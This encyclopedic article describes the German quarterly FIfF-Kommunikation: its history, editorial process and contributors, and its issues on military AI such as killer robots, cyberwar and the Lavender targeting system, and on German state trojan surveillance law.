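# FIfF-Kommunikation: the quarterly journal of Germany's computer scientists for peace

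## Who publishes the journal and how an issue is made

*FIfF-Kommunikation* is a German-language quarterly on computing and society. It regularly covers war, state surveillance and, increasingly in recent years, artificial intelligence and the companies that sell it. Its publisher is the Forum InformatikerInnen für Frieden und gesellschaftliche Verantwortung (Forum of Computer Scientists for Peace and Social Responsibility), or FIfF, an association of computing professionals with its office in Bremen. Issues normally come out in March, June, September and December and are numbered within each year, so 1/2026 is the March 2026 issue.

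About 250 computing specialists founded FIfF at a meeting at the University of Bonn on 2 June 1984, according to FIfF-Kommunikation 2/1988. But in FIfF-Kommunikation 2/2004 the computer scientist Hans-Jörg Kreowski, a founding member and by then FIfF's chair, put the meeting in the autumn, and a brochure about the association, FIfF's *[DIGITALISIERUNG] — [FRIEDEN] — [VERANTWORTUNG]* (2021), puts attendance at about 200. June must be right, because the daily *Frankfurter Rundschau* reported on the meeting on 4 June. According to that report, a passage of which was reprinted in FIfF-Kommunikation's *40 Jahre FIfF* (2024), the members wanted to inform the public about the links between state funding for information technology and its use in weapons, and to work out alternatives to military research. They also accepted some responsibility for the jobs that automation was destroying. FIfF had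 about 800 members in 1988 and about 700 in 2020, according to FIfF-Kommunikation 4/2020.

The association was founded partly because of a dispute over a leaflet. In 1983 five professors, three of them computer scientists, filed a constitutional complaint against early-warning and decision systems for nuclear war in Europe. NATO was about to station new medium-range missiles there, and the professors expected these to make such automatic systems necessary and an accidental nuclear war more likely. The Constitutional Court never took up the complaint. The professors wanted to tell members of the Gesellschaft für Informatik (GI), the German professional society for computing, about it through an insert in the society's journal *Informatik-Spektrum*, which was the usual channel, but the GI's board refused. Kreowski recalled that some members saw this as censorship and that the founding of FIfF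 was one consequence. His account covers only one side and doesn't include the board's reasons.

### From newsletter to journal

The journal began as a newsletter, the *Rundbrief*, which FIfF first sent out in August 1984 as an A5 booklet of typewriter and printer pages. Christiane Floyd, FIfF's first chair, wrote in her introduction that she hoped it would help members make and keep contact and develop a common outlook through discussion. The retrospective *FIfF – Impressionen aus 25 Jahren* quotes an article by Kreowski from that first issue. He was on the editorial team in 2026.

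In 1988 an editorial team in Munich gave the newsletter a uniform layout and its present name. Their first issue had 18 pages. The second, FIfF-Kommunikation 2/1988, sold for 1.50 marks and had eleven editors. They told readers that they were beginners and hoped to learn quickly from their mistakes. They had held one editorial meeting on the train to Salzburg, on the way to a lecture by Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist and one of his field's best-known critics, who helped to found FIfF. In their call for papers, the editors pleaded for drawings and comics. They asked authors to send manuscripts as plain text on 5¼-inch floppy disks, if possible without hyphenation.

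A new team in Paderborn followed in 1995, and the present layout dates from 2003. The cover of the December 2012 issue, *Informatik und Gesellschaft in ...*, still had the association's full name under the title. By the September 2018 issue, *Staatstrojaner*, the subtitle *Zeitschrift für Informatik und Gesellschaft* ("journal for informatics and society") had replaced it. *Informatik und Gesellschaft* is the German name for the academic field that studies the social effects of computing.

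The volume numbers count from the newsletter's first year, so 1988 is volume 5, 2024 is volume 41 and 2026 is volume 43. The cover of 1/2026 has 44, evidently a mistake, since 2/2026 has 43.

### Issue 1/2026 from front to back

The March 2026 issue of FIfF-Kommunikation, *Digitaler Humanismus für eine techno-öko-soziale Transformation der Weltgesellschaft*, has 68 pages. It opens with an editorial in which Stefan Hügel, FIfF's chair since 2009, introduces each article.

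The forum follows, with ten pages for material outside the main theme. Hügel opens this part too, with a letter to FIfF's members that is much more about politics than computing. In this issue he comments on the attack on Iran, the return of military registration in Germany, the Epstein files and the investor Peter Thiel's ideas about the Antichrist, with eighteen endnotes, mostly to the press. He discusses computing mainly when he writes that an infantry soldier has hardly any chance of surviving against AI-guided precision weapons and combat drones. The forum also contains an obituary, an essay by Markus Reinisch on AI as a doubtful story of progress, an essay by Heinz Bierbaum against militarisation, and an article in English by Sophia Robyn Merchant.

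The focus section (*Schwerpunkt*), a group of articles on one theme, fills 39 pages, more than half of the issue. It documents FIfF's annual conference, held in Vienna in November 2025 under the heading "digital humanism". Wolfgang Hofkirchner, who led the conference's organisers, also edited the section. The first issue of each year is regularly devoted to the previous autumn's conference. Hofkirchner opens by asking which work in computing people can still take responsibility for when several crises limit what they can do, and how to stop useless or harmful technologies from taking money away from useful ones. Nine articles from the talks and workshops follow. For an issue like this, the organisers do much of the selecting when they put together the conference programme.

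The next fourteen pages cover FIfF's prizes. FIfF gives a Weizenbaum medal for a person's contribution to the field and a Weizenbaum study prize for theses. One of the two study prizes went to Jeanette Kollien for a thesis on sustainability as a guiding idea for communication platforms. The other went to the media artist Ting-Chun Liu, who pointed a thermal camera at a graphics card and fed the pictures into an image generator running on the same card, which heated the card further. In her laudatory speech for Liu, Britta Schinzel also criticized the work. She found the aims and methods unclear, complained that terms shift in meaning, and thought the work was too ambitious for a diploma thesis. The editors printed the long version of the speech, including the criticism.

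Page 67 is the masthead, and the last page is the *SchlussFIfF*, a pun on *Schlusspfiff*, the final whistle. The last page carried joke meanings for ISDN, the digital telephone standard of the day, in 1988 and an apology in 2026.

### How the editors choose

A main editorial team of six runs the journal. Hügel coordinates it and is responsible for the contents under press law. Focus sections usually have their own editors, who can start early. In December 2021, the masthead page of FIfF-Kommunikation 4/2021 already listed Stefan Ullrich and Andrea Knaut for 4/2022, an issue on Weizenbaum's hundredth birthday, with a copy deadline eleven months away. The team also publishes calls for articles, such as one in 2/2024 for the next issue's focus on data protection. For 2009, the team planned the whole year as one series on FIfF's first 25 years, according to FIfF-Kommunikation's *Editorial* (2009).

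Issues do not always appear as planned. Hügel wrote in a postscript to FIfF-Kommunikation's *Editorial* (2012) that issue 4/2012 was meant to cover the German parliament's commission on the internet and digital society, but the team had to postpone that theme until the following year. In 2021 the journal combined two issues into one, 2+3/2021, which contained the second part of the 2020 conference.

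The masthead of FIfF-Kommunikation 1/2026 contains the nearest thing to an editorial policy. Contributions should stimulate discussion among specialists and inform the interested public, and signed articles give their authors' opinions. Both statements were in the 1988 masthead in almost the same words. In two sentences that were not, the editors commit the journal to FIfF's political aims and values and reserve the right to reject contributions in exceptional cases ("in Ausnahmefällen"). These two sentences were already in issue 1/2020.

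There is no mention of peer review. The editors decide what to print, and the masthead's wording suggests they lean towards printing submissions. A university professor's paper and an activist's appeal go through the same selection process, so readers have to judge each by the evidence in it.

People committed to FIfF's aims still disagreed in the journal, at least in the early years. In issue 2/1988, Kreowski argued that basic computer instruction for everybody was "Unfug" (nonsense). In the forum of issue 3/1988, a reader asked whether he seriously regarded a rational attitude to the risks and opportunities of information technology as nonsense too.

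A more awkward exchange involved Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), the American group on which FIfF was modelled. FIfF members had proposed that authors mark their papers as not intended for military use. The newsletter then reported that CPSR's chair, Gary Chapman, had blocked discussion of the idea at CPSR's annual meeting because CPSR was not an anti-militarist organisation. Chapman asked for a correction, and the Munich editors printed long extracts from his letter in FIfF-Kommunikation 2/1988. He explained that the meeting never votes on policy, so it was the wrong place for the proposal. He also argued that an openly anti-militarist group would end up on the fringe of public debate in the United States, and that some of the people who most needed to hear CPSR's message were serving in the armed forces. FIfF's chair, Reinhold Franck, apologised for the mistake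 and agreed that people in the military and the arms industry belonged in the discussion.

*FIfF-Kommunikation* published the Merchant article in 1/2026 after another outlet had rejected it. Merchant had gone to the WeAreDevelopers World Congress, a conference for programmers, to learn about developing software with AI tools, and an outlet that Hügel's editorial does not name asked her for a report. She wrote, among other things, about her disappointment with code that ran but that she could not explain. Hügel writes that the outlet refused the piece because it was not the success story they had expected. Merchant then offered it to *FIfF-Kommunikation*, and the editors accepted it, partly because they found it exciting and partly because they saw the refusal as an example of how people manufacture hype. Only one side of the story is on record, and the outlet may have had other reasons. Still,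 the decision fits an old habit. In 1988 the editors promised to print Bernd Schneider and Gerhard Wohland's reply to an *Informatik-Spektrum* article on the ethics of computing if that journal would not. FIfF itself goes back in part to a leaflet that the GI's board refused to send out.

The apology in the same issue concerns Teckids, a youth group that campaigns for children's equal participation in the digital world. Three of its members had performed an artistic piece at the BigBrotherAwards, a yearly negative prize for privacy violations. In 4/2025 the editors printed a text by the group without saying that it was under the GNU General Public License, a free licence that lets others copy and change a work under set conditions. They also left out a picture. Hügel put this down to carelessness and a misunderstanding, and the picture appeared on the last page of 1/2026.

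### Who writes

University researchers write much of the journal. The University of Erlangen-Nuremberg's research database lists three publications in it, two of which are 2015 articles on cybercrime by Brodowski and Freiling, classed as original journal articles. Students and recent graduates contribute through the study prize, which FIfF has awarded since 2010. Working professionals also contribute, including Daniel Guagnin, a research consultant who wrote on the design of technology in 1/2026, and Kirsten Bock, a lawyer and data protection specialist who wrote in 2/2024. Activist groups publish under their own names. The anniversary issue, 2/2024, has pieces from thirteen institutes and organisations, from the civil-rights group Digitalcourage to a university department in Bremen, as well as a position paper on targeted killing that FIfF wrote with two peace groups.

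The editors regularly reprint the speeches from the BigBrotherAwards and a selection of articles from netzpolitik.org, a German news site on digital rights. In issue 2/2024 the selection was four articles, on the tasks of the new federal data protection commissioner, police face recognition in Saxony, shops that track customers' skeletons, and the next European Commission. The netzpolitik.org articles give subscribers a digest of current news, but they offer little to anyone who already follows the site. The site also interviewed Kreowski and Rainer Rehak, FIfF's deputy chair since 2017, when FIfF turned forty.

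Largely the same people write the journal, edit it and run the association. Hügel is named beside six items in the contents of 1/2026. Of the six members of the main team, four have been FIfF's chair or deputy chair (Hügel, Kreowski, Dagmar Boedicker and Dietrich Meyer-Ebrecht), and a fifth, Ingrid Schlagheck, is its managing director. Meyer-Ebrecht also received the Weizenbaum medal in 1/2026 for his many years of work in FIfF. At least six contributors to 2/2024 had been on FIfF's advisory board in 2020. FIfF does not hide this, and an association of 700 people that produces four issues a year will always rely on the same few dozen. As a result, articles in the journal often present FIfF's own positions, and sharp outside criticism like Chapman's depends on somebody taking the trouble to write.

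### Money and access

A copy costs 7 euros, the same as in 2012 and up from 5 in 2004. Membership dues include the journal, and everyone else can subscribe for 28 euros a year, including postage. FIfF prints 1,200 copies, as many as in 1988. If membership is still near 700, that leaves about 500 for subscribers and other uses. Even if FIfF sold every copy at full price, an issue would bring in only 8,400 euros.

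The journal can reach more readers online, where FIfF publishes most articles on its website and complete issues as free PDFs. But the terms of use at the end of the 1/2026 file describe it as a service to members and subscribers, for private use only, and forbid others to offer it for download or add it to databases, lists or blogs. This is a little odd for an association that gave much of its 2024 conference to open-source software. The same issue's cover picture and nearly everything in FIfF's 2021 brochure are under Creative Commons licences that let anyone share them. The editors usually let people who ask reprint an article in return for a credit and two copies.

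### The neighbours, and the gap the editors saw

The Gesellschaft für Informatik (GI) publishes *.inf*, a magazine about computing for German readers. Its autumn 2023 issue, *Gar nicht cool* (2023), leads with the trouble that simple sensors can cause in smart homes and also covers quantum computing, robots in everyday life and computer art. It raises some social questions, such as what limits to set for the robots, but none of the four topics on the cover is military, and the tone is that of a professional society presenting its field to the public.

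The peace research journal closest to *FIfF-Kommunikation* is *Wissenschaft & Frieden* ("science and peace"), an interdisciplinary quarterly. FIfF is one of the organisations behind it. Computing is one of its many subjects, and its 2025 issues included one on rearmament and one on the turn to authoritarian politics. *Ausdruck*, the magazine of the Informationsstelle Militarisierung, a research and campaign group in Tübingen, follows German and European military policy, with technology as one of its topics. The editors of *FIfF-Kommunikation* treat such publications as allies more than rivals. Their masthead page lists the latest issues of *Wissenschaft & Frieden*, the civil-rights journal *vorgänge* and the data protection journal *DANA* beside their own, and Hügel took passages of his letter in 1/2026 from an editorial he had written for the newsletter of the Humanistische Union, another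 civil-rights association. *FIfF-Kommunikation* adds the point of view of people who build or study computer systems and object to some of their uses.

In the 2012 editorial, Hügel explained why such people need a place to publish. He recalled that in the early 1990s several universities set up professorships in informatics and society, a conference on the subject in Freiburg attracted wide notice, and books followed. Twenty years later, universities had cut many of those professorships or given them to other subjects, just when computers were entering every part of daily life. He conceded that FIfF could do little about it beyond awarding its study prize and collecting articles on the neglected subject, as the December 2012 issue did with contributions on schools, universities and work.

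The editorial gives no count of the lost chairs, so it is hard to say how steep the decline was. In the same issue, Rehak reported on a concrete case, the institute of Wolfgang Coy, a leading figure in the field, after Coy's retirement. The situation has since improved in places. The well-wishers in 2/2024 included the Weizenbaum Institute and a chair for science and technology for peace and security at the Technical University of Darmstadt, which work on some of the same topics under other names.

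## Issues on war: killer robots, cyberwar and AI targeting

War was FIfF's first subject, and the journal has covered it ever since. The focus section of the December 2011 issue, *Killerroboter, Cyberwar & Co*, covers armed robots, attacks on computer networks and the research institutions that contribute to such weapons. Ute Bernhardt, a founding member of FIfF, opens it with a short history. For years, she recalls, computer scientists treated anyone who asked about the military's influence on their field as disloyal. That ended when television showed guided bombs in the Gulf War of 1990–91. A few years later the German parliament's technology assessment office commissioned FIfF to study computing in warfare and what it meant for arms control.

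### Can a drone obey the law of war?

In 2011 the United States was hunting members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban with armed drones along the Afghan-Pakistani border. People at a command centre in Nevada still gave the order to fire. Hans-Jörg Kreowski expected that drones would soon receive a general order and then decide for themselves when to shoot. That is what he meant by an autonomous killer robot, and it is close to the usual definition of an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. He based his forecast on two US defence department plans, the later of which ran to 2036.

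The roboticist Ronald Arkin had argued that such machines could behave better than soldiers, since they never panic and could refuse an order whatever the consequences. Kreowski disagreed on computer science grounds. A machine that "decides" is running a program that people wrote, and programs have known limits. Some problems cannot be solved by any program, others would take too long to solve, and programs are rarely proved to do exactly what they should. Ethical behaviour might run into any of these limits. The law of war is written in ordinary language that is open to interpretation, so Kreowski thought it hopeless to turn it into a working program. An autonomous weapon would then be as blind as a landmine, and he wanted states to ban it as they had banned biological and chemical weapons. His title asks whether killer robots belong before a war crimes court, and he answered that the commanders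 commit the crime and the developers share the guilt.

Most of this shows only what might go wrong. Kreowski lists reasons why a program might be unable to behave ethically, but he doesn't prove that it would be. Arkin's argument requires only that a robot kill fewer civilians than frightened soldiers do, and Kreowski never makes that comparison. He writes that drone strikes had killed far more civilians than fighters, but he supports this with five news headlines rather than a count of deaths.

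His point about proof has held up better, because programs that learn from data are even harder to check than the hand-written ones he had in mind. But he also dismissed machine intelligence as a set of very narrow imitations, and general-purpose AI has made that judgement outdated.

### Who builds the drones, and who opens the sky

Two other articles in FIfF-Kommunikation 4/2011 rest on much firmer evidence. In an article with 44 endnotes, the political scientist Eric Töpfer traced how manufacturers were trying to get drones into civilian airspace. Armies bought too few drones to make them cheap, so the industry needed police forces, border guards and other civilian customers. Aviation law was an obstacle. In 2002 the lobby group EURO UVS persuaded two European aviation bodies to set up a task force on the rules. More than half of its roughly 40 members came from industry, and the lobby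 group's president kept the minutes. By 2008 the European Defence Agency and the manufacturers had a plan for military and civilian drones to cross European borders freely by 2015. Töpfer granted that some civilian uses made sense, but objected that the main purpose was to keep military superiority affordable.

Otto Reger, a peace campaigner, read the annual reports of the IOSB, a Fraunhofer institute in Karlsruhe and Ettlingen that specialises in image processing. It had 500 staff and a budget of about 42 million euros. Its products included software that evaluates pictures from the army's LUNA reconnaissance drone, and one group worked on laser radar that could guide missiles to their targets. Managers from arms companies sat on its advisory board beside defence ministry officials. Reger noticed that the institute's texts never used the words "war" and "death". These details support his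 claim that the institute helped to make killing more efficient. He does not give the military share of the budget, however, so readers can't tell whether weapons were the institute's main business or a sideline to work such as detecting poison in drinking water.

### Cyberwar and its limits

Ingo Ruhmann, another founding member, defined cyberwar as the use of malicious software by states against computers and networks. He treated it as a small part of information warfare, in which armies try to influence, spy on or destroy whatever an opponent uses to communicate. He described an escalating series of methods that starts with influencing the media before a conflict, moves to spying and malicious software, and ends with physical destruction, up to a nuclear explosion that burns out electronics over a wide area. He argued that the line between war and peace blurs because the milder methods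 are used in peacetime. US Army doctrine listed the media, campaign groups and unauthorised users among possible opponents, and Ruhmann concluded that the military could regard any internet user as a possible opponent.

Ruhmann's examples were the attacks on Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008, and Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010. The attacks on Georgia fit his definition badly, because the American investigation he cites found that the attackers were civilians who knew of Russia's military plans in advance but acted without direct help from Russian authorities. Stuxnet fits better, since it targeted one Siemens control system and turned up around Iran's nuclear programme, and Ruhmann inferred from the enormous effort needed to create it that a state was behind it.

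He expected military involvement to cause an arms race like the one in electronic warfare, where each jamming device leads to a counter-device. Jamming mostly harms armies, but malicious software can also disable the power and water supply. He therefore wanted international limits on information warfare, safer systems, and more specialists in the civilian teams that respond to attacks. By his count, Germany had been creating new centres without adding many people, and its new internet security centre started with ten staff.

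In the same issue, Stefan Hügel reviewed a book by the security researcher Sandro Gaycken, who proposed a different remedy. Gaycken thought that ordinary security measures could not stop a skilled military attacker and that critical systems should be taken off the network altogether. Ruhmann's own example, Stuxnet, counts against that idea because it spread mainly offline. Gaycken also doubted that states could agree on rules when nobody can be sure who attacked. Ruhmann was more hopeful, since the Georgian case had shown that investigators could reconstruct an attack afterwards. He knew of no case in which they had done so quickly enough to choose a response, though an arms control treaty would probably not need proof that quickly.

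### A nuclear war by mistake, as imagined in 1986

The same issue reprints a talk that Kreowski gave at FIfF's 1986 conference. It begins with an invented news bulletin dated between 1995 and 2005. Technicians partly switch off the power to American battle stations in space as a test. Because of a programming error, the computers on board register this as an attack. The president, Donald McTrouve, fires three nuclear missiles at the Soviet Union, and the Soviets fire back before anyone notices the mistake. More than 400 people die. A 1,000-page inquiry report attributes the disaster to an unlucky chain of events and recommends measures against human error.

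The target was the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, which would have needed about ten million lines of almost faultless code. Kreowski also argued that although few computer scientists worked directly on weapons, the military was the field's richest customer and adopted every promising result. He therefore called the whole field "zivilitärisch", a blend of the German words for civilian and military. He asked colleagues to imagine a kind of computing whose results would be useless in war. He did not describe one, and it's hard to see how anybody could, because he counted even pattern recognition and reliability among the dangerous topics.

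### AI goes to war, 2021

Ten years later, FIfF-Kommunikation made AI the focus of its issue *Künstliche Intelligenz zieht in den Krieg* (2021). Kreowski and Aaron Lye planned and edited the focus section and a dossier of the same name, which FIfF produced with the journal *Wissenschaft und Frieden* and enclosed with the issue. The articles in the focus section cover nuclear early-warning systems, Amazon's cloud services for American intelligence agencies and the military, armed drones, and how computer science could contribute to arms control. FIfF also printed an article by Christoph Marischka on German technology policy, under which start-ups and venture capital are supposed to play a central role in both arms and civilian markets.

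In their opening editorial, *Künstliche Intelligenz zieht in den Krieg*, Kreowski and Lye (2021) complain about the enormous fuss over AI since its successes at chess and Go. Their main argument is that every military power believes AI will secure superiority, and none can bear to fall behind. Each therefore spends more money and assigns more people, and the main result is more weapons on every side. They add that AI research began fairly peacefully in 1956, and that the Pentagon's Strategic Computing Initiative (1983–1992) turned it towards war and helped make it a large field.

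The argument is a better case for an agreement between states than for restraint by one state, because a country that stops alone falls behind if the others are right about AI. Diehl and Lambach (2022), in *(K)ein „AI Arms Race“?*, also dispute the label, because they see clear competition over AI but not a classic arms race. Kreowski and Lye themselves do not attribute everything to AI. In *Künstliche Intelligenz im Dienst des Militärs*, a survey for the Humanistische Union, they write that armed forces adopt new systems, with or without AI, as soon as they expect an advantage.

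The other argument concerns the same fear as Kreowski's 1986 story. In an article in the same focus section, Karl Hans Bläsius and Jörg Siekmann examine AI in the systems that warn of a nuclear attack. A false alarm is more dangerous when two nuclear powers are already threatening each other, or when something else happens at the same moment that seems to confirm it, because the people on duty then have much more reason to believe it. AI may sort sensor data faster, but it can't learn from past nuclear missile attacks, because there have been none. This seems the best argument in the issue because it doesn't depend on anyone's view of pacifism, and a general could accept it.

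The focus section closes with an appeal by AI researchers to stop the arming of German drones and to outlaw autonomous weapons. The first demand failed within months, when the budget committee of the German parliament approved missiles for the army's Heron TP drones in April 2022.

### Lavender

In his 2021 article *War on Error*, which FIfF also published in that focus section, Christian Heck criticized Western forces in Afghanistan for looking too long at phone numbers, GPS data and movement profiles instead of the people behind them. Kreowski, who runs the journal's regular Cyberpeace column, credits Heck with the preparatory work for "Targeted Killing", a position paper that FIfF published with the working group against armed drones and the Informationsstelle Militarisierung in FIfF-Kommunikation 2/2024. Kreowski cut his column, named after FIfF's campaign against cyberwar, to a short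 notice in that issue, partly because the paper appeared separately.

Targeted killing is the planned killing of selected individuals by a state. The three groups describe how Israel's army did this in Gaza after Hamas killed about 1,200 people and took some 240 hostages on 7 October 2023. A system called Lavender searched data on people for patterns typical of known Hamas fighters and marked those who matched. A second system, Where's Daddy?, tracked them until they went home. The army then bombed the house, usually at night and with the family inside. A third system, The Gospel, marked buildings instead of people.

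The groups took nearly all of this, including their figures, from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed Israeli soldiers and intelligence staff for *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew site Local Call. They write that on some days Lavender had up to 37,000 people marked. Intelligence staff checked several hundred of its choices by hand and found about 90 per cent of them correct. The rest included police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of fighters, people with the same name as a fighter and people who had inherited a fighter's phone. In the first weeks the army accepted 5 to 20 civilian deaths for a low-ranking target, and more than 100 for a senior commander. The groups admit that nobody outside the army knows how it did its check or which legal standard it used.

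They don't mention that one of Abraham's sources reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, the figure that would have helped their argument most. They also leave out the army's reply, which the *Guardian* published in April 2024. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists. It called the system a database for comparing intelligence sources and said that analysts had to examine every target independently. The sources and the army could both be describing a database with a score for each person, so their accounts may be closer than they look. The real conflict is over how much the human check was worth, and there the army's official rule is set against the testimony of anonymous witnesses.

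It is fair to read the ten per cent error rate as 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked by mistake. But multiplying 37,000 by the allowance of 5 to 20 civilians gives 185,000 to 740,000, which should not be used as an estimate of deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list and the allowance was a maximum. The groups call it cruel to apply this calculation to 37,000 people, but they do not explain why the result is not a death toll.

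They are also careless about Palantir. They write that the American company's AI platform was very probably used in Gaza, but their endnote documents only a partnership between Palantir and the Israeli defence ministry.

### From the facts to a war crime

The groups demand that the world outlaw targeted killing with systems like Lavender as a war crime, but they don't explain how existing law applies. International law forbids attacks aimed at civilians and attacks in which the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain, but it does not forbid every attack that kills them. It also requires attackers to do everything feasible to check that a target is a military one.

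If Abraham's witnesses are right, the army probably broke these rules often. By their account, it allowed up to 20 civilian deaths for any low-ranking fighter instead of weighing each attack, and it bombed people at home because they were easier to find there, which made harm to families part of the method. Twenty seconds is also hardly enough time to check a target. The accusation is serious, but a prosecutor would still need evidence about particular attacks and what the commanders knew.

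None of it depends on AI, though. Officers with a list on paper could have set the same allowance and bombed the same houses. In the groups' own example, from Kabul in August 2021, an American drone killed an aid worker and nine others, most of them children, because people had misread what they saw. To condemn the software as well, one has to show that it is unlawful however an army uses it, and the groups' conclusion weakens that case. They compare Lavender to a big, inaccurate bomb, but most bombs are unlawful only when used in certain ways, and the groups themselves insist that soldiers cannot hand over responsibility to a machine.

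Their material does support a narrower demand, that states forbid attacks on people picked out only by a statistical pattern and require a real investigation of each name. Armies use these systems for their speed, but a system that produces thousands of names makes careful checking impractical. Such a rule would have stopped much of what Abraham describes, and a court could apply it.

Both sides can cite one of the soldiers in the paper. This soldier trusted a statistical mechanism more than a comrade who had lost a friend two days earlier, which is almost exactly Arkin's argument from 2009. But the soldier also said that the machine did it coldly, and that this made it easier. The three groups see that as the danger, and the numbers of civilian deaths the army was ready to accept support their view.

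### The case for military AI, and the civil clauses

Supporters of military AI rarely defend anything like Lavender. Matthias Klaus of the German Institute for Defence and Strategic Studies, a military think tank, objects that the public associates all military AI with killer robots. In *Wars without LAWS*, Klaus (2022) wants to discuss military AI beyond the debate about lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the conservative CDU, called for more AI in the German armed forces in March 2026.

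Some of the reasons appear in the journal itself. Reger quotes a Fraunhofer researcher who wanted better sensors because German troops abroad were outnumbered. The "Targeted Killing" paper mentions GhostPlay, a German research project on defence against drone swarms. Its head, Gary Schaal, says faster data processing would give soldiers more time for ethical decisions. That is a reasonable hope when the target is a drone, but the Lavender case suggests that an army under pressure may use the time it saves to pursue more targets.

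The journal's contributors have mostly answered such arguments by defending civil clauses, in which universities commit themselves to research for civilian purposes only. In FIfF-Kommunikation 4/2011, Ralf Streibl responded to the objection that nobody can separate civilian from military research when most results serve both. He conceded that the grey area was growing, and argued that the clauses mattered for this very reason, because they oblige researchers to ask early on who might use their work and for what. This is a good answer, but it turns the clause from a ban into a duty to discuss. Streibl was less convincing on the objection that a dangerous world requires armies. Following the peace researcher Johan Galtung, he classed that belief as part of "cultural violence", the ideas that make violence seem legitimate, but this doesn't show that the belief is false.

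In March 2024 a congress in Frankfurt adopted a declaration supporting civil clauses, which commit universities to civilian research. FIfF signed it, and FIfF-Kommunikation 2/2024 printed it. The declaration says more than 70 universities have such clauses and accuses arms companies and their political allies of trying to undermine them. It also calls for renewed scientific cooperation with Russia, two years after the invasion of Ukraine. In July 2024 Bavaria's parliament banned civil clauses at the state's universities.

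### What came true

Kreowski's 2011 forecast partly came true. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used drones able to attack without a link to an operator, although the panel did not establish whether they had killed anyone that way. He did not foresee Lavender's division of labour, in which software proposes names and a person approves them in seconds. A ban on weapons that act without a human decision would not cover this arrangement.

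Töpfer was right about the direction and the delays. He doubted that the European Commission's workshops would bring a breakthrough, and common EU rules for civilian drones took effect only at the end of 2020, five years after the industry's target date for opening airspace to them. Ruhmann was also right about an arms race. The German army's unit for network operations was to start with 76 people, and in 2017 the army set up a command for cyberspace. The international limits he hoped for remained weak. In 2015 UN members endorsed a norm against damaging other countries' critical infrastructure, but it is voluntary.

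States have been discussing a ban on autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014. In 2023 the members of the treaty on inhumane conventional weapons asked a group of experts to draft elements of an agreement and report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. They did not decide whether the agreement would be binding. At the end of 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, with Russia among the three against. The treaty's members, however, decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a ban. At the end of 2025 the experts were still revising their draft.

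## Issues on state surveillance: the state trojan and the overall surveillance account

The December 2011 issue on killer robots also contains a letter from Stefan Hügel to FIfF's members about German police software. The Chaos Computer Club, an association of hackers, had just published its analysis of a state trojan, a program that authorities secretly install on a suspect's device. The letter is titled "#0zapftis", after what Bavarians shout when they tap the first barrel at the Oktoberfest.

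In FIfF-Kommunikation 4/2011, Hügel classed the state trojan's interception of communications as lawful, but its ability to take screenshots, load further functions and read or change any file as unlawful. A court in Landshut had already objected to an investigation in which the software sent a screenshot from the suspect's computer every 30 seconds, and the Bavarian interior ministry had replied that it took a different legal view. Hügel recalled that in the 1970s the state dismissed postmen whose loyalty to the constitution it doubted, and asked how many unconstitutional acts officials had to commit before they came under the same suspicion.

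That is polemic, since an official who exceeds a power doesn't necessarily want to abolish the constitution. But the complaint itself was fairly narrow. The police were allowed to use the tool and went beyond what was allowed. Seven years later, Hügel doubted that the tool's use could be kept within the limits of any permission.

### Reading messages and searching a device

Police who tap a line get only scrambled data if the suspect uses an encrypted messenger. A state trojan gets around this by reading messages on the device itself, where they are not encrypted. German law distinguishes two uses. In source interception (*Quellen-Telekommunikationsüberwachung*), police may read only ongoing communications, much as with a phone tap. In an online search (*Online-Durchsuchung*), they may go through everything on the device, including photos, diaries and old documents.

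The authorities' main argument is that they are "going dark", losing access they used to have as criminals adopt new technology that investigators can't follow. The lawyer Benjamin Derin responds to this argument in FIfF-Kommunikation's *Überwachungs-Gesamtrechnung* (2019). He lists attacks that police failed to prevent for reasons other than a lack of powers, as well as a murder in Berlin's biker scene. According to the trial court, police knew of the murder plan at least five days ahead, partly from ordinary phone tapping, and did nothing. Derin's cases show that more powers would not have prevented these failures, but not how many other investigations encryption has blocked, which is the authorities' complaint.

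The longest treatment of the subject is an article by the lawyer Anja Heinrich and Hügel in *Informatik und Gesellschaft*, issue 3/2018 of FIfF-Kommunikation. It argues only one side, but in detail. They took much of it from a submission against a police bill in Lower Saxony by the Humanistische Union, on whose board they both sat.

They begin with the legal history. Police and intelligence services first used state trojans without any specific law. In 2007 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that online searches in criminal cases required such a law. In February 2008 the Constitutional Court struck down North Rhine-Westphalia's rules for its domestic intelligence service and recognised a basic right to the confidentiality and integrity of computer systems. Parliaments responded with new laws. The Federal Criminal Police Office received both powers in 2009, and the Constitutional Court demanded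 tighter rules in 2016. Since August 2017 investigators have been able to use both powers in ordinary criminal cases.

### Can the law keep the software within limits?

Heinrich and Hügel doubt that source interception can stay separate from an online search. To read an email before encryption, the software has to capture it when even the writer may not have decided whether to send it. Police therefore also receive drafts that nobody sends, which are not communication. Heinrich and Hügel also cite the program from 2011, which could do far more than intercept, but this is weaker evidence because it concerns one badly made program. The point about drafts applies more widely, though a carefully written program might wait until the user presses "send", a possibility they don't discuss.

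The authors worry that online searches intrude on what German law calls the core of private life, such as intimate conversations and diary entries, which the state must leave alone. The Constitutional Court accepted that software that copies a whole device can hardly avoid copying such material. It therefore moved most of the protection to a later stage, where an independent body removes private material before the police see it. The authors reply that the violation has already happened by then and that filtering can only make up for it. They are right that the Court lowered the standard to fit the technology. Still, copying a diary does less harm if a judge deletes it unread than if a detective reads it.

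Their criticism of the Lower Saxony bill is more concrete:

- Police could search a device to prevent an attack on any person's life, health or freedom, whereas the Court had spoken of terrorist offences.
- The bill covered every "information technology system" a person used, which could include a networked pacemaker.
- Police could extend an interception by three months at a time without any upper limit.
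- They could carry on after reaching the core of private life if stopping would reveal the surveillance.

They also say that the bill required no judge's order for source interception, because a cross-reference was missing, but earlier in the same article they write that it did. Perhaps the legislators made a drafting error. Lower Saxony's parliament passed a revised bill in May 2019 and kept both powers.

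The authors go too far when they conclude that data collected by a state trojan have no forensic value. Software that can read a device can usually change it as well, so police or suspects could tamper with the results, but courts routinely deal with evidence that somebody could have tampered with. The police therefore have to document what they did, and the authors explain why that is hard on a machine that someone else controls.

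### The flaw that stays open

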